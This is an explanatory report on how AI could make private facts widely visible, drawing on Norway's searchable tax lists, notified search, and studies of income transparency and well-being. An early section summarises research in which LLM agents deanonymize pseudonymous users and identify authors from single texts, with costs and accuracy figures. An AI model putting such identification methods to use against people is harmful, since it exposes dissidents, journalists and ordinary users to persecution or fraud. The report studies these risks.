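# AI-enabled radical visibility: the evidence from public tax records, open salaries and anti-corruption disclosure

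## What could AI make visible, and what can past disclosures tell us?

Radical visibility is a condition in which people, companies or governments can cheaply find or infer almost any fact about almost anyone, such as what a neighbour earns, who wrote an anonymous complaint or which official took a bribe. No society has reached it. Artificial intelligence (AI) brings it closer. Many facts about people have stayed private only because finding them took so much work, and AI systems can now do much of that work for a few dollars.

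Some writers expect AI-enabled visibility to make officials more honest and pay fairer. Others expect it to lead to envy and persecution, and to make people too cautious to defy authority or convention. Governments and employers have already tried limited forms of this visibility by publishing incomes, salaries and audit results, and researchers have measured what happened afterwards.

### Three routes to visibility

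A fact about a person can become known because someone recorded it, found it by searching existing records, or inferred it from other facts. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy*, an essay posted to an online forum in 2026, argues that AI makes all three easier.

Recording was getting cheaper before AI. No police force could afford an officer on every corner, but a network of shopkeepers' cameras can cover most of a city. People also record themselves. Over 21 million American drivers share driving data with insurers in exchange for discounts of up to 40%, according to AI Frontiers' *Opt-In Surveillance Is Approaching* (2026). Wearable AI devices that record their owner's whole day already exist.

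A recording that nobody has time to watch exposes very little, so cheaper searching matters as much as cheaper cameras. Detectives who checked the phone records of everyone in Los Angeles after each murder would spend most of their hours on irrelevant people, and that inefficiency has protected those people. A system that reads each record for pennies removes this protection. AI surveillance became the subject of a public dispute in early 2026, when Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, insisted that the US government not use Claude for domestic surveillance of citizens. The Pentagon reportedly wanted Claude to analyse data that could include Americans' movements, card payments and web searches (Yank-Jacobs, 2026, *The age of spying*).

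Inference means deriving an undisclosed fact from other data, with some chance of error. By 2018 an AI system could estimate a person's age, sex and smoking status from a picture of the retina. That same year, Wang and Kosinski trained a system to guess sexual orientation from dating photographs. It was right about 80% of the time and human judges about 60%, on a sample where random guessing would have scored 50%. Critics replied that the system had mostly picked up styling choices rather than facial features. This matters to someone trying to stay hidden, because people can change their styling. Inferences are also more likely than records to be wrong, the person concerned may never hear of them, and false matches multiply when a system scans a large population.

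### How far AI has already come

A fact has practical obscurity when anyone is allowed to find it but finding it takes effort. One reader of *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* remembered a student game in which players hunted each other with toy weapons. The organisers revealed the targets at nine in the morning. By ten the reader had used a social media page and a public timetable to work out which lecture hall their target would be leaving, and was waiting outside. All of this information was public, and most people on that campus were safe from strangers mainly because strangers had no reason to look for it.

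Pseudonymous accounts on the internet have had the same protection. Privacy researchers established long ago that a few details can single a person out. Postal code, birth date and gender are enough for 87% of the US population. But turning such details into a name took either structured data or hours of a skilled investigator's time. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) measured how that effort changes when large language models (LLMs), the systems behind AI chatbots, do the investigating.

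The researchers studied 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had publicly linked their accounts to their professional profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent with web access a description of each person. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338, or 67%. It gave a wrong name in 25 cases and no name in nearly all the others, so its precision, the share of its answers that were right, was 90%. Running the agent cost between $1 and $4 per profile, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct identification.

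A second test involved finding a known person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At 99% precision, the LLM-based method found 45.1% of the target accounts, compared with 0.1% for a method adapted from the best-known pre-LLM research.

Both results probably overstate the danger to a careful user. People who link an account to their real name have usually not been guarding their anonymity, and Lermen and colleagues say the 338 edited profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. They expect the low rate of wrong answers to hold up better in harder cases than the high rate of right ones. A smaller trial used people whose names had actually been withheld, scientists whose interviews Anthropic had published in partly redacted form. The agent produced 11 names from 33 transcripts, and the researchers judged nine of them correct but could not be certain.

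Later in 2026, evidence emerged that a model may not need to search at all to identify a writer. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument, the journalist Kelsey Piper described how Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised her from unpublished drafts. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) then tested this systematically by giving models a single text and asking who wrote it, with no web access and no list of candidates. The strongest model, Claude Fable 5.2, named the author of 55% of 15,136 peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. The organisers had never made the reviews or their authorship public, so the model could not have memorised the answers. On recent comments from the discussion site Reddit, it named the right account 31% of the time, compared with 17% for Claude Opus 5.5, which is less than two months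 older.

Accuracy varied widely around these averages. Fable 5.2 was right 69% of the time for Reddit users with more than 500 posts in a forum over the previous year, and 2% of the time for inactive users. It identified every story in the test by an author with more than 10,000 reader ratings on the book site Goodreads, and 4% of stories by authors with no profile there. People are more exposed when more of their writing was in a model's training data, and peer reviewers at a scientific conference have published far more than most people. So this technique cannot yet identify "almost anyone". But it can identify more people when models spend more computation on each text. For a small group of accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as only a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest setting to 38% at the highest. The model's confidence scores also make it more useful to a snoop than a 31%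 hit rate suggests. When it put its confidence at 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time, and a user could discard the other answers.

However, someone who puts all their reports and letters through an AI writing assistant may unintentionally become somewhat harder to identify. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, found that these assistants make people's prose more alike, cutting the variance in writing complexity by 21–50%. Among peer reviews that a detector labelled as AI-generated, the models that Desai and colleagues tested identified the author only 1–4% of the time. Running one's own text through a paraphrasing tool helps less. It lowered Opus 5.5's accuracy on Reddit comments from 16.8% to 10.4%, because the paraphrase kept the content, which can also identify the writer. Deleting old posts does not affect models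 already trained on them.

### What people hope for and what they fear

The best-known case for visibility is *The Transparent Society* (1998), by the physicist and science fiction novelist David Brin. Its opening chapter, *The Challenge of an Open Society*, describes two cities of the near future where cameras cover the public spaces. In one city only the police can see the pictures, while in the other everyone can, and there are cameras inside the police stations as well. Brin takes the cameras as given and argues about who should be allowed to look. He writes in *DAVID BRIN's transparency page* that citizens have restrained the powerful "by insisting that everybody get to see", never by blinding them. He was still making the argument at a convention in Seattle in August 2025. Cosmic Log's *How watching the watchers could help stop Big Brother* (2025) reports that another speaker there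 gave the current example of people who follow the vans of US immigration agents and post their location, so that others can protest or get away.

Later defenders of transparency have expected more from it than Brin did. A forum essay that borrows his title, *The Transparent Society*, puts policing catastrophic technology first. In its example, if someone discovered an easy way to make a lethal virus, laboratory workers could notice a colleague who had read about the method and gone into the lab at three in the morning. The essay also predicts less rape, trafficking and murder, and says the public could trust politicians and police because it could check what they did.

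The hope for fairer pay is more modest and has a separate history. A worker who cannot see what colleagues earn cannot tell whether her employer underpays her, and has little to bargain with. The European Union now requires pay disclosure among workers. *Transparency for Gossip, Opacity for the State*, a commentary hostile to such rules, argues that open incomes cause shame and envy, citing Norway's searchable tax records.

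A more serious fear is persecution. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* describes three ways people can respond when a hidden trait becomes easy to see: they can accept it, pretend not to know, or purge the people who have it. Its author, who is gay, thinks growing visibility helped make homosexuality ordinary in America, but notes that knowing who is gay would also let a boys' school expel its gay pupils. The technology only reveals the trait, and persecution also requires someone willing to act on it. Lermen and colleagues say likely users include governments that want to unmask dissidents and journalists, and criminals who want to profile targets before defrauding them.

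People could end up conforming even if nobody persecutes them. AI Frontiers describes a process that economists call unraveling. Suppose that AI assistants that have observed their owners' lives can vouch for their owners' character. The people with the best records share the assessment first, because it sets them apart. Everyone who has not shared now looks a little worse, so the next-best group shares too. This continues until silence looks suspicious and hardly anyone can refuse without hurting their reputation, even though each person who shares has consented.

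The fear of state control directly challenges Brin's argument. Schneier (2008), in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, granted that mutual disclosure preserves the balance between people of equal power, but argued that it fails to do so between unequals. If a police officer and a driver know each other's secrets, the officer can arrest the driver, while the driver can file a complaint. Brin (2008), in *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, defended the view that freedom is safest when all citizens know enough to hold each other accountable. Readers of the later forum essay argued Schneier's side. One asked how much it helps to watch police who "still have all the guns". Another predicted that any such scheme would stop halfway, exposing ordinary people while those at the top found a good excuse to avoid exposure. The essay's author replied that a scheme which stalled there should be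 undone completely, but didn't explain who would have the power to undo it.

The halfway outcome has at least one small precedent. In the early 2020s, hobbyists used public records to track the private jets of Elon Musk, Taylor Swift and other celebrities. The celebrities objected, and Cosmic Log notes that in April 2025 the US aviation regulator changed its rules to keep such flight information from the public.

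### Why disclosure regimes are evidence

In each of these predictions, a fact becomes visible, somebody reacts to it, and the person it concerns gains, suffers or changes course. A transparency regime, meaning a law, policy or practice that makes a class of facts available to others, starts this chain of cause and effect for one kind of fact. If visible incomes cause envy, envy should have appeared where incomes became visible. Likewise, officials who expected exposure should have stolen less public money if exposure deters theft.

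Disclosure regimes differ, however, and a result from one may be a poor guide to another. Disclosure to an authority, such as a tax return that only the tax office reads, has little in common with publishing the same figures to the whole country. We can compare regimes on five features.

| Feature | At one end | At the other end | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see | An authority, such as a tax office or auditor | Everyone | Envy and gossip need an audience |
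| Whether the looker is seen | Notified search: the target learns who looked | Anonymous search | People may pry less when the target will know |
| Who can act on the fact | A body that can fine, dismiss or prosecute | People who can only complain or shame | Exposure may change little if nobody can impose a cost |
| Whether the fact is a record or an inference | An official record | An estimate from other data | Wrong estimates harm people who did nothing |
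| How many facts are open | One, such as income | Most of a person's life | One fact is easier to manage or explain than all of them |

The AI searches described above sit near the right-hand end on most rows. Anyone with a few dollars can run one, the target gets no notice, and the answer is an inference. Past regimes mostly released a single fact from an official record, so they are good evidence about how people treat a true fact, but much weaker evidence about errors or about the exposure of a whole life at once. They may also be a skewed sample, because legislatures tend to publish what their voters can tolerate. A country that opened its tax records without much trouble may have been unusually trusting to begin with.

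### How researchers separate cause from coincidence

Suppose a country publishes everyone's income, and the incomes reported to the tax office then rise by 8%. Publication may have frightened tax evaders into honesty, but the economy may also have grown. To separate these effects, researchers need to estimate how reported incomes would have changed without publication.

A natural experiment is a change that nobody made for research, but that affected some people and left similar people alone, so the two groups can be compared. For example, a pay-reporting law might cover only firms with 50 or more employees. A firm with 51 workers probably resembles one with 49 in most other respects. Whether the comparison is fair depends on how firms ended up on each side of the threshold. If firms cut staff to stay below 50, the two groups no longer match.

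Researchers often analyse such changes with difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in the affected group with the change in an unaffected group. If average reported income rises from 100 to 108 in a region that publishes incomes, and from 90 to 95 in a neighbouring region that does not, the estimated effect is (108 − 100) − (95 − 90) = 3. The neighbour's rise of 5 is used as the estimate of what would have happened without publication. The two regions need not start at the same level, but the method assumes that they would have moved in parallel if neither had published. Researchers cannot observe this directly, so they usually check whether the two moved together in earlier years. That makes the assumption more plausible but does not prove it, because a tax reform or a factory closure may have affected only one region in the year of the change.

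A randomised trial avoids most of this trouble. A lottery decides, for instance, which towns get an audit or which employees learn their colleagues' pay, so the groups differ only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a chance difference is likely to be. A trial can show a few thousand workers their colleagues' salaries for some months, but it cannot randomly assign half the world's countries to make incomes public for a generation, and slow changes in manners or trust may take about that long to appear.

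A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies into one estimate, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. This helps prevent reading too much into a single striking result, but flaws in the evidence carry over into the estimate. If researchers don't publish studies that found no effect, the pooled effect will be too large. An average of audits that led to prosecutions and leaflets that led to nothing may not describe either, so the spread of results across different kinds of disclosure regime is often more informative than the average.

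## When everyone's income is searchable, who looks?

Norway has published its residents' incomes, wealth and taxes since at least 1863, but for well over a century it took some effort to see them. Officials laid out paper lists at the local tax office or city hall for three weeks a year. Each list covered one municipality, so anyone curious about a cousin in another town had to go there and search through thousands of names. In some municipalities, people could instead buy printed tax directories that resembled phone books (Czarny, 2024, *Tax and income transparency in Norway from 2001 to 2014*). Local newspapers also ranked the richest people in their area.

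In the autumn of 2001 a Norwegian newspaper put the country's tax records online with a search box, and the other major newspapers soon did the same. Anyone with an internet connection could then search by surname to find relatives or by postal code to find neighbours (Perez-Truglia, 2019, *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*). The disclosure law had barely changed, and the records had been public for generations, but looking someone up now took a few seconds at home instead of a trip to a government office.

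AI is now making many other records easier to find, so Norway's experience is some guide to who looks when information that was always public becomes easy to find.

### Opening the lists and narrowing them again

Norwegian politicians spent the next 13 years adjusting how easy it was to search. In 2004 the tax authority began to publish a national list, and newspapers lost their electronic copies. Everyone had to use the official search tool, which was open for three weeks a year. This probably reduced searching very little, because newspapers embedded the tool in their own websites and most people searched in the weeks after the figures came out anyway.

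In 2007 Parliament let newspapers have copies of the tax lists again, and the records were at their most open in the years that followed. One newspaper released an app that connected to Facebook and ranked a user's friends by income. Another app let users tap a point on a map to see what everyone living nearby earned. Search engines indexed the records, so googling a Norwegian's name could bring up their tax record at the top of the results. The Norwegian media called the habit of looking up other people's incomes "tax porn". Part of the attraction came from linking the tax lists to other data, since neither the lists nor Facebook alone could show what a user's friends earned.

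In 2011 parliament made the tax authority's website the only place where the general public could search. Journalists could still get the full lists if they agreed not to republish them or pass them on. Everyone else had to log in with an electronic ID and could make at most 500 searches a month, a limit meant to prevent bulk downloads. The finance ministry's consultation paper on further restrictions, *Høringsnotat om innstramminger i reglene om offentlige skattelister* (2014), notes that the ban on republishing also kept others from electronically combining the lists with other personal data on the internet. Norway adopted the paper's main proposal in 2014, and people have since been able to see who looked them up.

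### Who looked, and at whom

In a 2007 Synovate survey of a representative sample of Norwegian taxpayers, about 40% said they had used the online lists. The true share may have been higher, since some people would not have wanted to admit it. One website reported 29.4 million searches in the year after it published the 2007 records, or about 7.5 for every internet user in the country. Its owners had a motive to exaggerate, but their figure left out rival sites and apps. Google data, which are harder to inflate, show that in 2010 Norwegians searched for the tax lists more often than for the weather, and in the week of the release more often than for YouTube.

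People kept searching after login became compulsory. According to Finansdepartementet, 762,794 users made just under 15 million searches in 2012, and 920,896 users made slightly over 17 million in 2013. The 2013 users were about a quarter of all adults and averaged 18 searches each. They made more than 10 million of those searches in the first three weeks. Logging in was a nuisance, but it did not expose users, because the system scrambled their ID numbers so that even the tax authority could not trace who had looked at whom.

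In 2010 a majority of the finance committee in Stortinget, Norway's parliament, argued that publishing the tax lists strengthens critical debate about tax and can help society keep a check on the tax authorities. *Search the tax lists*, a public guide from the tax authority, Skatteetaten, still gives a similar reason.

When Synovate surveyed users of searchable income records, about 77% said they had searched out of curiosity or for fun, and only 2% for monitoring, such as uncovering tax evasion. Asked whom they had looked up, 61% named close relatives, 53% themselves, 42% friends, 26% colleagues, 23% neighbours, 18% celebrities and 6% politicians.

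People may misreport their motives, but browsing records support their accounts. Perez-Truglia examined 200,000 browser sessions from 2010 that included a visit to one of the popular tax-list sites. Profiles with at least 100 visits, which would include well-known athletes and politicians, received less than 3% of the traffic. Companies harvesting data also accounted for little of it, since users who opened more than 100 profiles in a session made up only 0.27% of visits. The typical visitor looked up several people who were of no interest to the general public.

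The lists could still be useful for accountability. In a country of just under four million adults, 2% of the 40% who used the lists is around 30,000 people. Someone who is just nosy can also notice that a neighbour with an expensive boat reports almost no income. Tips from people who spotted such oddities have exposed many tax cheats, according to newsinenglish.no's *Tax lists released, snooping reduced*. The chance that somebody will look may also deter evasion. *Taxes on the Internet* (Bø, Slemrod and Thoresen, 2015) found that business owners reported about 3% more income where online publication had increased access the most.

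The lists were a poor tool for finding out whether an employer underpays its workers, another purpose people often hope transparency will serve. They give net income, which combines wages with capital gains, business profits and benefits, and subtracts deductions. A worker who saw a higher figure for a colleague could not tell whether the colleague had a better salary or had sold some shares. The figures can mislead even more at the top. The industrialist Kjell Inge Røkke appeared in the lists for 2014 with a taxable income of zero and a taxable fortune of 10 billion kroner. In December 2026, Vest-Telemark Blad's *Skatteetaten har publisert skattelistene for 2025* (2026) quoted the director of the tax authority, Nina Schanke Funnemark, as saying that the lists do not show people's wages or what their property is really worth.

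### When the target can see who looked

By January 2014 Norway's finance ministry wanted to reduce many people's discomfort with the online lists without making incomes secret. It considered opening the search for only three weeks a year, but most searches already took place in those weeks. It also considered taking the lists off the internet, but that would largely have abandoned a long-standing principle of Norwegian law. It settled on a mild form of notified search, in which people would get no alert but could log in to see the name, birth year and postal area of everyone who had looked them up, and when. The ministry expected this to make many people hesitate to search out of pure curiosity.

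Searches fell sharply under the new rule, which let people see who had looked them up. By nine o'clock on the first morning, the tax authority had counted 80,177 searches, compared with 726,661 by the same time a year earlier, newsinenglish.no reported. Over the full year, searches fell by 88%, from 17 million to just over 2 million. The number of people searching fell by almost half, to about 502,000, and they looked up about four people each instead of 18. Perez-Truglia says the number of people logging in did not fall much, because most now came to find out who had searched for them.

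There was no comparison group, since the rule applied to the whole country at once. But searches had risen the year before, and the fall was visible on the first morning. The figures and the people entitled to see them had stayed the same, so it is hard to think of another cause for a fall of nearly nine-tenths. The effect has also lasted. Norwegians made about 1.3 million searches between the release of the lists in late 2025 and the next release on 2 December 2026, according to Vest-Telemark Blad.

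Only a little over 280,000 people checked who had looked them up in that period. The deterrent seems to work even though most people never check. Searchers cannot know in advance who will, and being caught looking up a friend or a sister-in-law is embarrassing enough that even a small chance of it may deter them.

The drop suggests that most earlier searches were ones people would not have wanted the target to know about. Perez-Truglia takes this as evidence of snooping, and the survey supports that reading. However, a worker who suspects that a colleague earns more, or someone who suspects a neighbour of tax fraud, also has a reason to avoid being seen. Notifying targets may have discouraged these people too, and the totals do not show how many useful searches Norway lost along with the idle ones. People could stay hidden by paying a company 100–200 kroner to search on their behalf, though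 few did.

Notified search also requires every search to go through one system. Between 2007 and 2011, several newspapers ran their own copies of the lists, so no one could have given taxpayers a complete record of who had looked. The rule became practical only after parliament had closed off the other sources. An AI agent that pieces together a person's life from the open web does not go through any such system, so copying Norway's solution would require someone to control access to the underlying records or log what the agents do.

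Logging searches creates its own privacy problem. To show taxpayers who had searched for them, the Norwegian tax authority had to start recording who searched for whom, which its earlier system had prevented it from knowing. The ministry responded by warning people before they searched and keeping the log for no more than a year.

### What the search log showed

Researchers could now study actual searches instead of asking people what they remembered. Reck, Slemrod and Vattø (2022), in *Public disclosure of tax information*, analysed about a million searches made in 2014 and 2015. They treated the searches as a social network, with each search linking a searcher to a target, and examined who the searchers and targets were, how alike they were and how often targets searched back.

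About a quarter of the searches were between people who shared a household or a workplace. The study does not identify the relationships behind the rest, but Synovate's respondents had often named friends, neighbours and relatives. Most searchers looked up people similar to themselves. The main exception was young people on low incomes, who also looked up older, successful people and celebrities. Reck and colleagues concluded that people mostly searched to compare themselves with others. They found no sign that people reported more income after discovering that someone had searched for them.

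This sample probably understates how much people pry when they can search anonymously, because it includes only searches that people were willing to put their name to. Yet even among those, checking on other people's taxes was not the main motive. People who want to know how they are doing in life usually want to compare themselves with a former classmate or a colleague, so a billionaire's tax return is of little use to them. If people use AI search in the same way, an ordinary person's exposure will come largely from acquaintances, who already know enough to connect a fact with the rest of that person's life.

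### The rules today, and in neighbouring countries

Norway has largely kept its 2014 system. Anyone aged 16 or over can log in and open up to 500 people's figures a month, and nobody can opt out of the lists. The lists exclude children, homeless people, people with secret addresses and anyone whose entry could reveal that they are a client of some service. *Slik søker du i skattelistene* (Hole, 2026) explains that a search becomes visible to the person searched for only when the searcher opens their figures, so they are not shown who only browses the list of matching names. Companies cannot see who has looked them up, and searches for them are unlimited.

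Journalists still receive the full lists, so the rich and famous have gained much less privacy than everyone else. On the morning of the December 2026 release, Klar Tale's *Disse er Norges rikeste* (2026) named the heir Gustav Magnar Witzøe as the richest person in the country and reported that influencers and politicians had also earned a lot. This division makes some sense if the aim is accountability, because the press can examine powerful people without their permission, while a man who looks up his brother's income has to let his brother find out that he looked.

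Sweden, Finland and Iceland also treat tax records as public, but none has made searching them as easy as Norway did between 2001 and 2013. Perez-Truglia described their rules as of 2019. Swedes had to request a return by phone and could not do so anonymously, although a private company also sold searches online. Finns had to visit the tax office in person, where a few dozen journalists turned up on the day of the release, and only the 10,000 richest Finns were searchable online. Iceland opened its records for two weeks a year. Far fewer people seem to have looked in Sweden and Finland than in Norway, where searches ran into the millions, so the legal right to see tax records is a poor predictor of how many people will look at them.

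Other countries might not tolerate even the Norwegian version. Czarny notes that in 2008 the Italian tax authority put the 2005 incomes of all 38.5 million taxpayers online, and widespread protests quickly forced it to block access. Italians had no long experience of public tax lists to make the change easier to accept. People whose records AI makes searchable will often be in a similar position, since few of them expected strangers to read what they wrote or what others recorded about them.

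## Does seeing others' incomes make people less happy?

Opponents of Norway's online tax lists said that the lists hurt people with low incomes. Economists had a reason to take this seriously, because the income comparison model holds that people's well-being depends partly on how their income compares with other people's, as well as on what it can buy. A nurse whose pay rises by 5% may feel no better off if everyone she knows gets 5% too. This would explain why richer people within a country are happier than poorer people, while average happiness does not seem to rise much as the whole country gets richer, though economists still argue about the second finding.

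The model is hard to test. Several studies found that people on the same income are less happy when their neighbours earn more, but rich areas also tend to be expensive, so the same salary buys less there. A change in Norway in 2001 avoided this problem by making people's incomes much easier to see without altering the incomes themselves. If comparisons matter, this should have helped richer Norwegians and hurt poorer ones, widening the gap in well-being between them. Perez-Truglia tested this prediction in a 2020 study in the *American Economic Review*.

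### Measuring the gap

The data came from a postal survey that went to a new representative sample of Norwegians every other year from 1985 to 2013 and produced 48,570 usable responses. People described themselves as very happy, quite happy, not particularly happy or not at all happy. From 1999 they also rated their satisfaction with life in five steps. Perez-Truglia converted the answers into standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers typically differ, and ranked households by income from 0 (the poorest) to 1 (the richest). The main regression was:

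well-being = α₁ × rank + α₂ × rank × after + controls + year effects + error

The variable "after" equals 1 from 2001 onwards and 0 before. The coefficient α₁ is the difference in well-being between the richest and the poorest household before 2001, among people of the same age, sex, education and family situation. The coefficient α₂ is how much that difference grew once the lists went online. The year effects account for anything that made all Norwegians happier or unhappier in a particular year. This is a version of difference-in-differences in which people's exposure to the change varies with their income rank. If the income comparison model is right, α₂ should be positive.

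The gap in happiness between richer and poorer people was initially 0.311 (α₁) and grew by 0.090 (α₂), or 29%. The table gives this result and three others from the same survey.

| Gap between richest and poorest household, in standard deviations | Before the lists went online | 2001–2013 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.311 | 0.401 | 29% |
| Life satisfaction | 0.585 | 0.707 | 21% |
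| Where people think they rank | 2.172 | 2.357 | 8.5% |
| Whether people feel their income is adequate | 1.290 | 1.351 | 4.7% |

In the model, before 2001, Norwegians at the 90th percentile of household income were 0.249 standard deviations happier than those at the 10th (a rank difference of 0.8 × 0.311). Afterwards the gap was 0.321 (0.8 × 0.401). The extra 0.072 is small in everyday terms. If the four possible answers are scored from 1 to 4, it comes to about 0.04 of a point. That is the change you would see if four in every hundred people at the 90th percentile moved up one answer, say from "quite happy" to "very happy", and nobody at the 10th percentile changed theirs. The lists therefore widened a fairly small gap by about 29%, but the estimate is imprecise, and its standard error is compatible with an increase of anything from about 9% to 49%.

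### Did the tax lists cause it?

Perez-Truglia found no sign that the happiness gap was already growing before the lists went online. When the analysis treated 1997 as the year of the change, the estimated change in the gap for 1997–2000 was only 0.001. The gap grew in 2001 and stayed larger for the next 12 years. Allowing for a steady trend over the whole period left the estimate of this increase at about the same size, 0.098, but made it much less certain. Perez-Truglia could not test for an earlier change in life satisfaction because the survey asked about it only once before the lists went online.

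If the lists widened the happiness gap, the effect should have been smaller among people who were rarely online. The survey did not ask about home internet access until 1999, so Perez-Truglia predicted it from characteristics such as age and education and split each year's respondents in half. The gap grew by 56% in the half more likely to have access and barely changed in the other half (−0.004).

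The more connected half was also younger and better educated, so another event that affected such people around 2001, such as the dot-com collapse, could have produced the same pattern. Germany also went through that collapse and the spread of the internet, but did not open its tax records. Across 108,209 German survey responses, the life satisfaction gap barely changed (0.018), and it changed no differently for people with good internet access. However, the German survey had no question about happiness, and the difference between Norway and Germany in life satisfaction is only suggestive (p = 0.09).

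Any other explanation would therefore have to involve something that happened in Norway but not in Germany, began around 2001, lasted 12 years and mostly affected younger and better-educated people. Perez-Truglia knew of no tax or welfare reform that fits, and Norwegian income inequality hardly changed. This makes it quite likely that the lists widened the gap, but it is much less clear by how much.

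Another weakness of happiness surveys is that nobody knows whether the step from "quite happy" to "very happy" is as large as the step below it. If the steps are uneven, some results can change sign. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) reran the analyses of more than 70 well-being papers to test other spacings. Some spacing, however odd, could reverse about 60% of the estimates. No spacing could reverse Perez-Truglia's finding that the happiness gap grew more among people with better internet access. The matching result for life satisfaction, which was already statistically weak, could be reversed, but only by a spacing far more uneven than most people seem to use. Kaiser and Lepinteur used the original data, so their check doesn't show whether the same effect would appear in another country.

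### Learning one's rank and being seen

Most people think they are closer to the middle of the income distribution than they are, probably because they judge by the people around them, who tend to have similar incomes. In the Norwegian survey, only 16% of the richest tenth said their economic situation was much better than average, and only 25% of the poorest tenth said theirs was much worse. A searchable tax list could correct both groups' beliefs. Rich people would be pleased to learn that they are richer than they thought, and poor people would be disappointed to learn that they are poorer.

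The third row of the table suggests that some of this happened, because people's beliefs about their rank became more accurate. But those beliefs changed too little to explain the change in happiness. If income affected happiness only through where people think they rank, an 8.5% larger gap in perceived rank would widen the happiness gap by 8.5%, from 0.311 to about 0.337. The actual figure was 0.401. Learning one's rank would therefore account for less than a third of the increase, and even less if money also makes people happier through what it buys. People with poor internet access also became more accurate about their rank, yet the happiness gap among them did not change.

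This calculation may miss some of what people learned, because the question asked them to compare themselves with "other Norwegians". A man who discovers that his brother earns twice as much may be upset without changing his view of where he stands in the country.

Yamamura (2021), in *Where do I rank?*, directly tested how learning one's income rank affects well-being. In a Japanese online survey, 2,331 randomly chosen people learned where their household income placed them among people of their age, education and region. They then rated their happiness and life satisfaction, as they had two weeks earlier. Once people knew their rank, a higher one made them happier and more satisfied, except among those who were especially trusting or keen to return favours. Yamamura also reports that learning one's rank lowered well-being whatever the rank was. So information about income rank can affect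 people even when nobody else sees it. But these people answered within moments of learning their rank, while the larger gap in Norway lasted for years.

Perez-Truglia suggests two other explanations. Acquaintances may have treated Norwegians better or worse after looking up their incomes, or Norwegians may simply have felt proud or ashamed that others could look. The lists and press coverage may also have made people think about money more often. The survey cannot separate these explanations, which have different implications for policy. If the harm comes from being seen, removing names from published data would prevent most of it. If it comes from learning one's rank, an AI assistant that privately estimates how its user's income compares with that of former classmates could cause the same disappointment without exposing anyone.

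In comments published by the American Economic Association, Perez-Truglia argued against treating transparency as all or nothing. The study proposes publishing average pay or pay ranges by employer and occupation, so that workers can see whether they are underpaid without seeing what a particular colleague earns.

The Norwegian result also gives a rough estimate of how much of the happiness that comes with a higher income is due to comparison. If comparisons played no part before 2001 and caused all of the increase afterwards, they made up 0.090 of the later gap of 0.401, or 22%. Norwegians surely compared cars and houses before the lists went online, so the true share is probably higher. Five earlier studies in several countries imply shares of between 35% and 82%. However, 22% is a minimum only if comparisons caused the whole increase, and some of it may have come from people thinking about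 money more.

### Did the average Norwegian become less happy?

The happiness gap between rich and poor can grow because the rich become happier, the poor become less happy, or both. The regression above cannot distinguish between these cases, so it does not show that the lists made Norwegians less happy on average.

To estimate the average effect, Perez-Truglia compared people with better and worse internet access, assuming that the lists had little effect on the second group. Average happiness in the better-connected group changed by 0.014 standard deviations relative to the other, which is indistinguishable from zero, and there was no detectable change in life satisfaction. If the assumption holds, average happiness is unlikely to have fallen by more than about 0.02 standard deviations. Perez-Truglia concludes that the lists transferred well-being from poorer people to richer ones. This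 is reasonable given the wider happiness gap between richer and poorer people and the stable average, and it fits with polling in which poorer households were more likely to oppose the lists. But the survey questioned different people each time, so Perez-Truglia could not track whether individual poorer people became less happy.

The survey also did not record who had searched the lists or whom they had looked up. A cleaner who never went online but whose neighbours all knew her income counts as someone with poor internet access, even though the lists may have affected her a great deal. Most people answered between late September and early December, around when new tax figures came out, so the effect may have been weaker during the rest of the year. On the other hand, the study may have understated the effect because it ranked people against the whole country, when they probably care more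 about how they compare with friends and relatives. The data end in 2013, the year before Norway began telling people who had looked them up, so the study cannot show whether the gap shrank when searches fell by 88%.

Norwegians do not seem unusually concerned with other people's incomes. In a European survey, they rated the importance of comparing incomes at 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 6, close to the average of 2.30 in 21 other countries.

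### Finland's tax day

People who feel worse about their place in the income distribution might want the government to change it. Perez-Truglia reported in an early draft that the Norwegian lists had changed attitudes to redistribution, but left this claim out of the 2019 version. Better evidence comes from Finland, where the tax authority gives the media the names and incomes of everyone who earned more than €100,000 on the first working day of November. Newspapers report heavily on the incomes of celebrities and business owners, and in 2019 the number of articles mentioning income differences jumped for a few days.

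*Does income transparency affect support for redistribution* (Dunaiski and Tukiainen, 2024) uses a large European survey conducted in Finland every other autumn. It compares people interviewed in the ten days before the tax day with people interviewed in the ten days after, excluding the last three days before it in case early coverage had already influenced them. Across 3,789 people interviewed between 2002 and 2018, support for the government reducing income differences was 0.04 points higher after the tax day on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.2 points either way. The tax day may have had a small effect, but a large one is unlikely.

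The tax day did seem to make people think the top tenth's earnings were more unfairly high, by 2.5 points on a nine-point scale. However, this question appeared in only one year, and the estimate is based on 247 people. Among the 94 with below-median incomes, the estimated rise was 5.5 points, which is implausibly large for a few days of news. The tax day may well have increased the sense of unfairness, but these estimates don't reliably show by how much.

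Two groups did change their views on redistribution. Support fell by about one point among the richest tenth and rose by 0.6 among people aged 15 to 24. Dunaiski and Tukiainen suggest that top earners were defending their position, and that young people had seen fewer tax days and so learned more from this one. Both explanations are plausible, but the study tested ten income groups and seven age groups, so about one result would look significant by chance. Life satisfaction in the poorest tenth also fell, by 0.9 standard deviations, after the tax day. This resembles the finding from Norway, but the same caution applies, and the drop is several times the entire change in the Norwegian gap.

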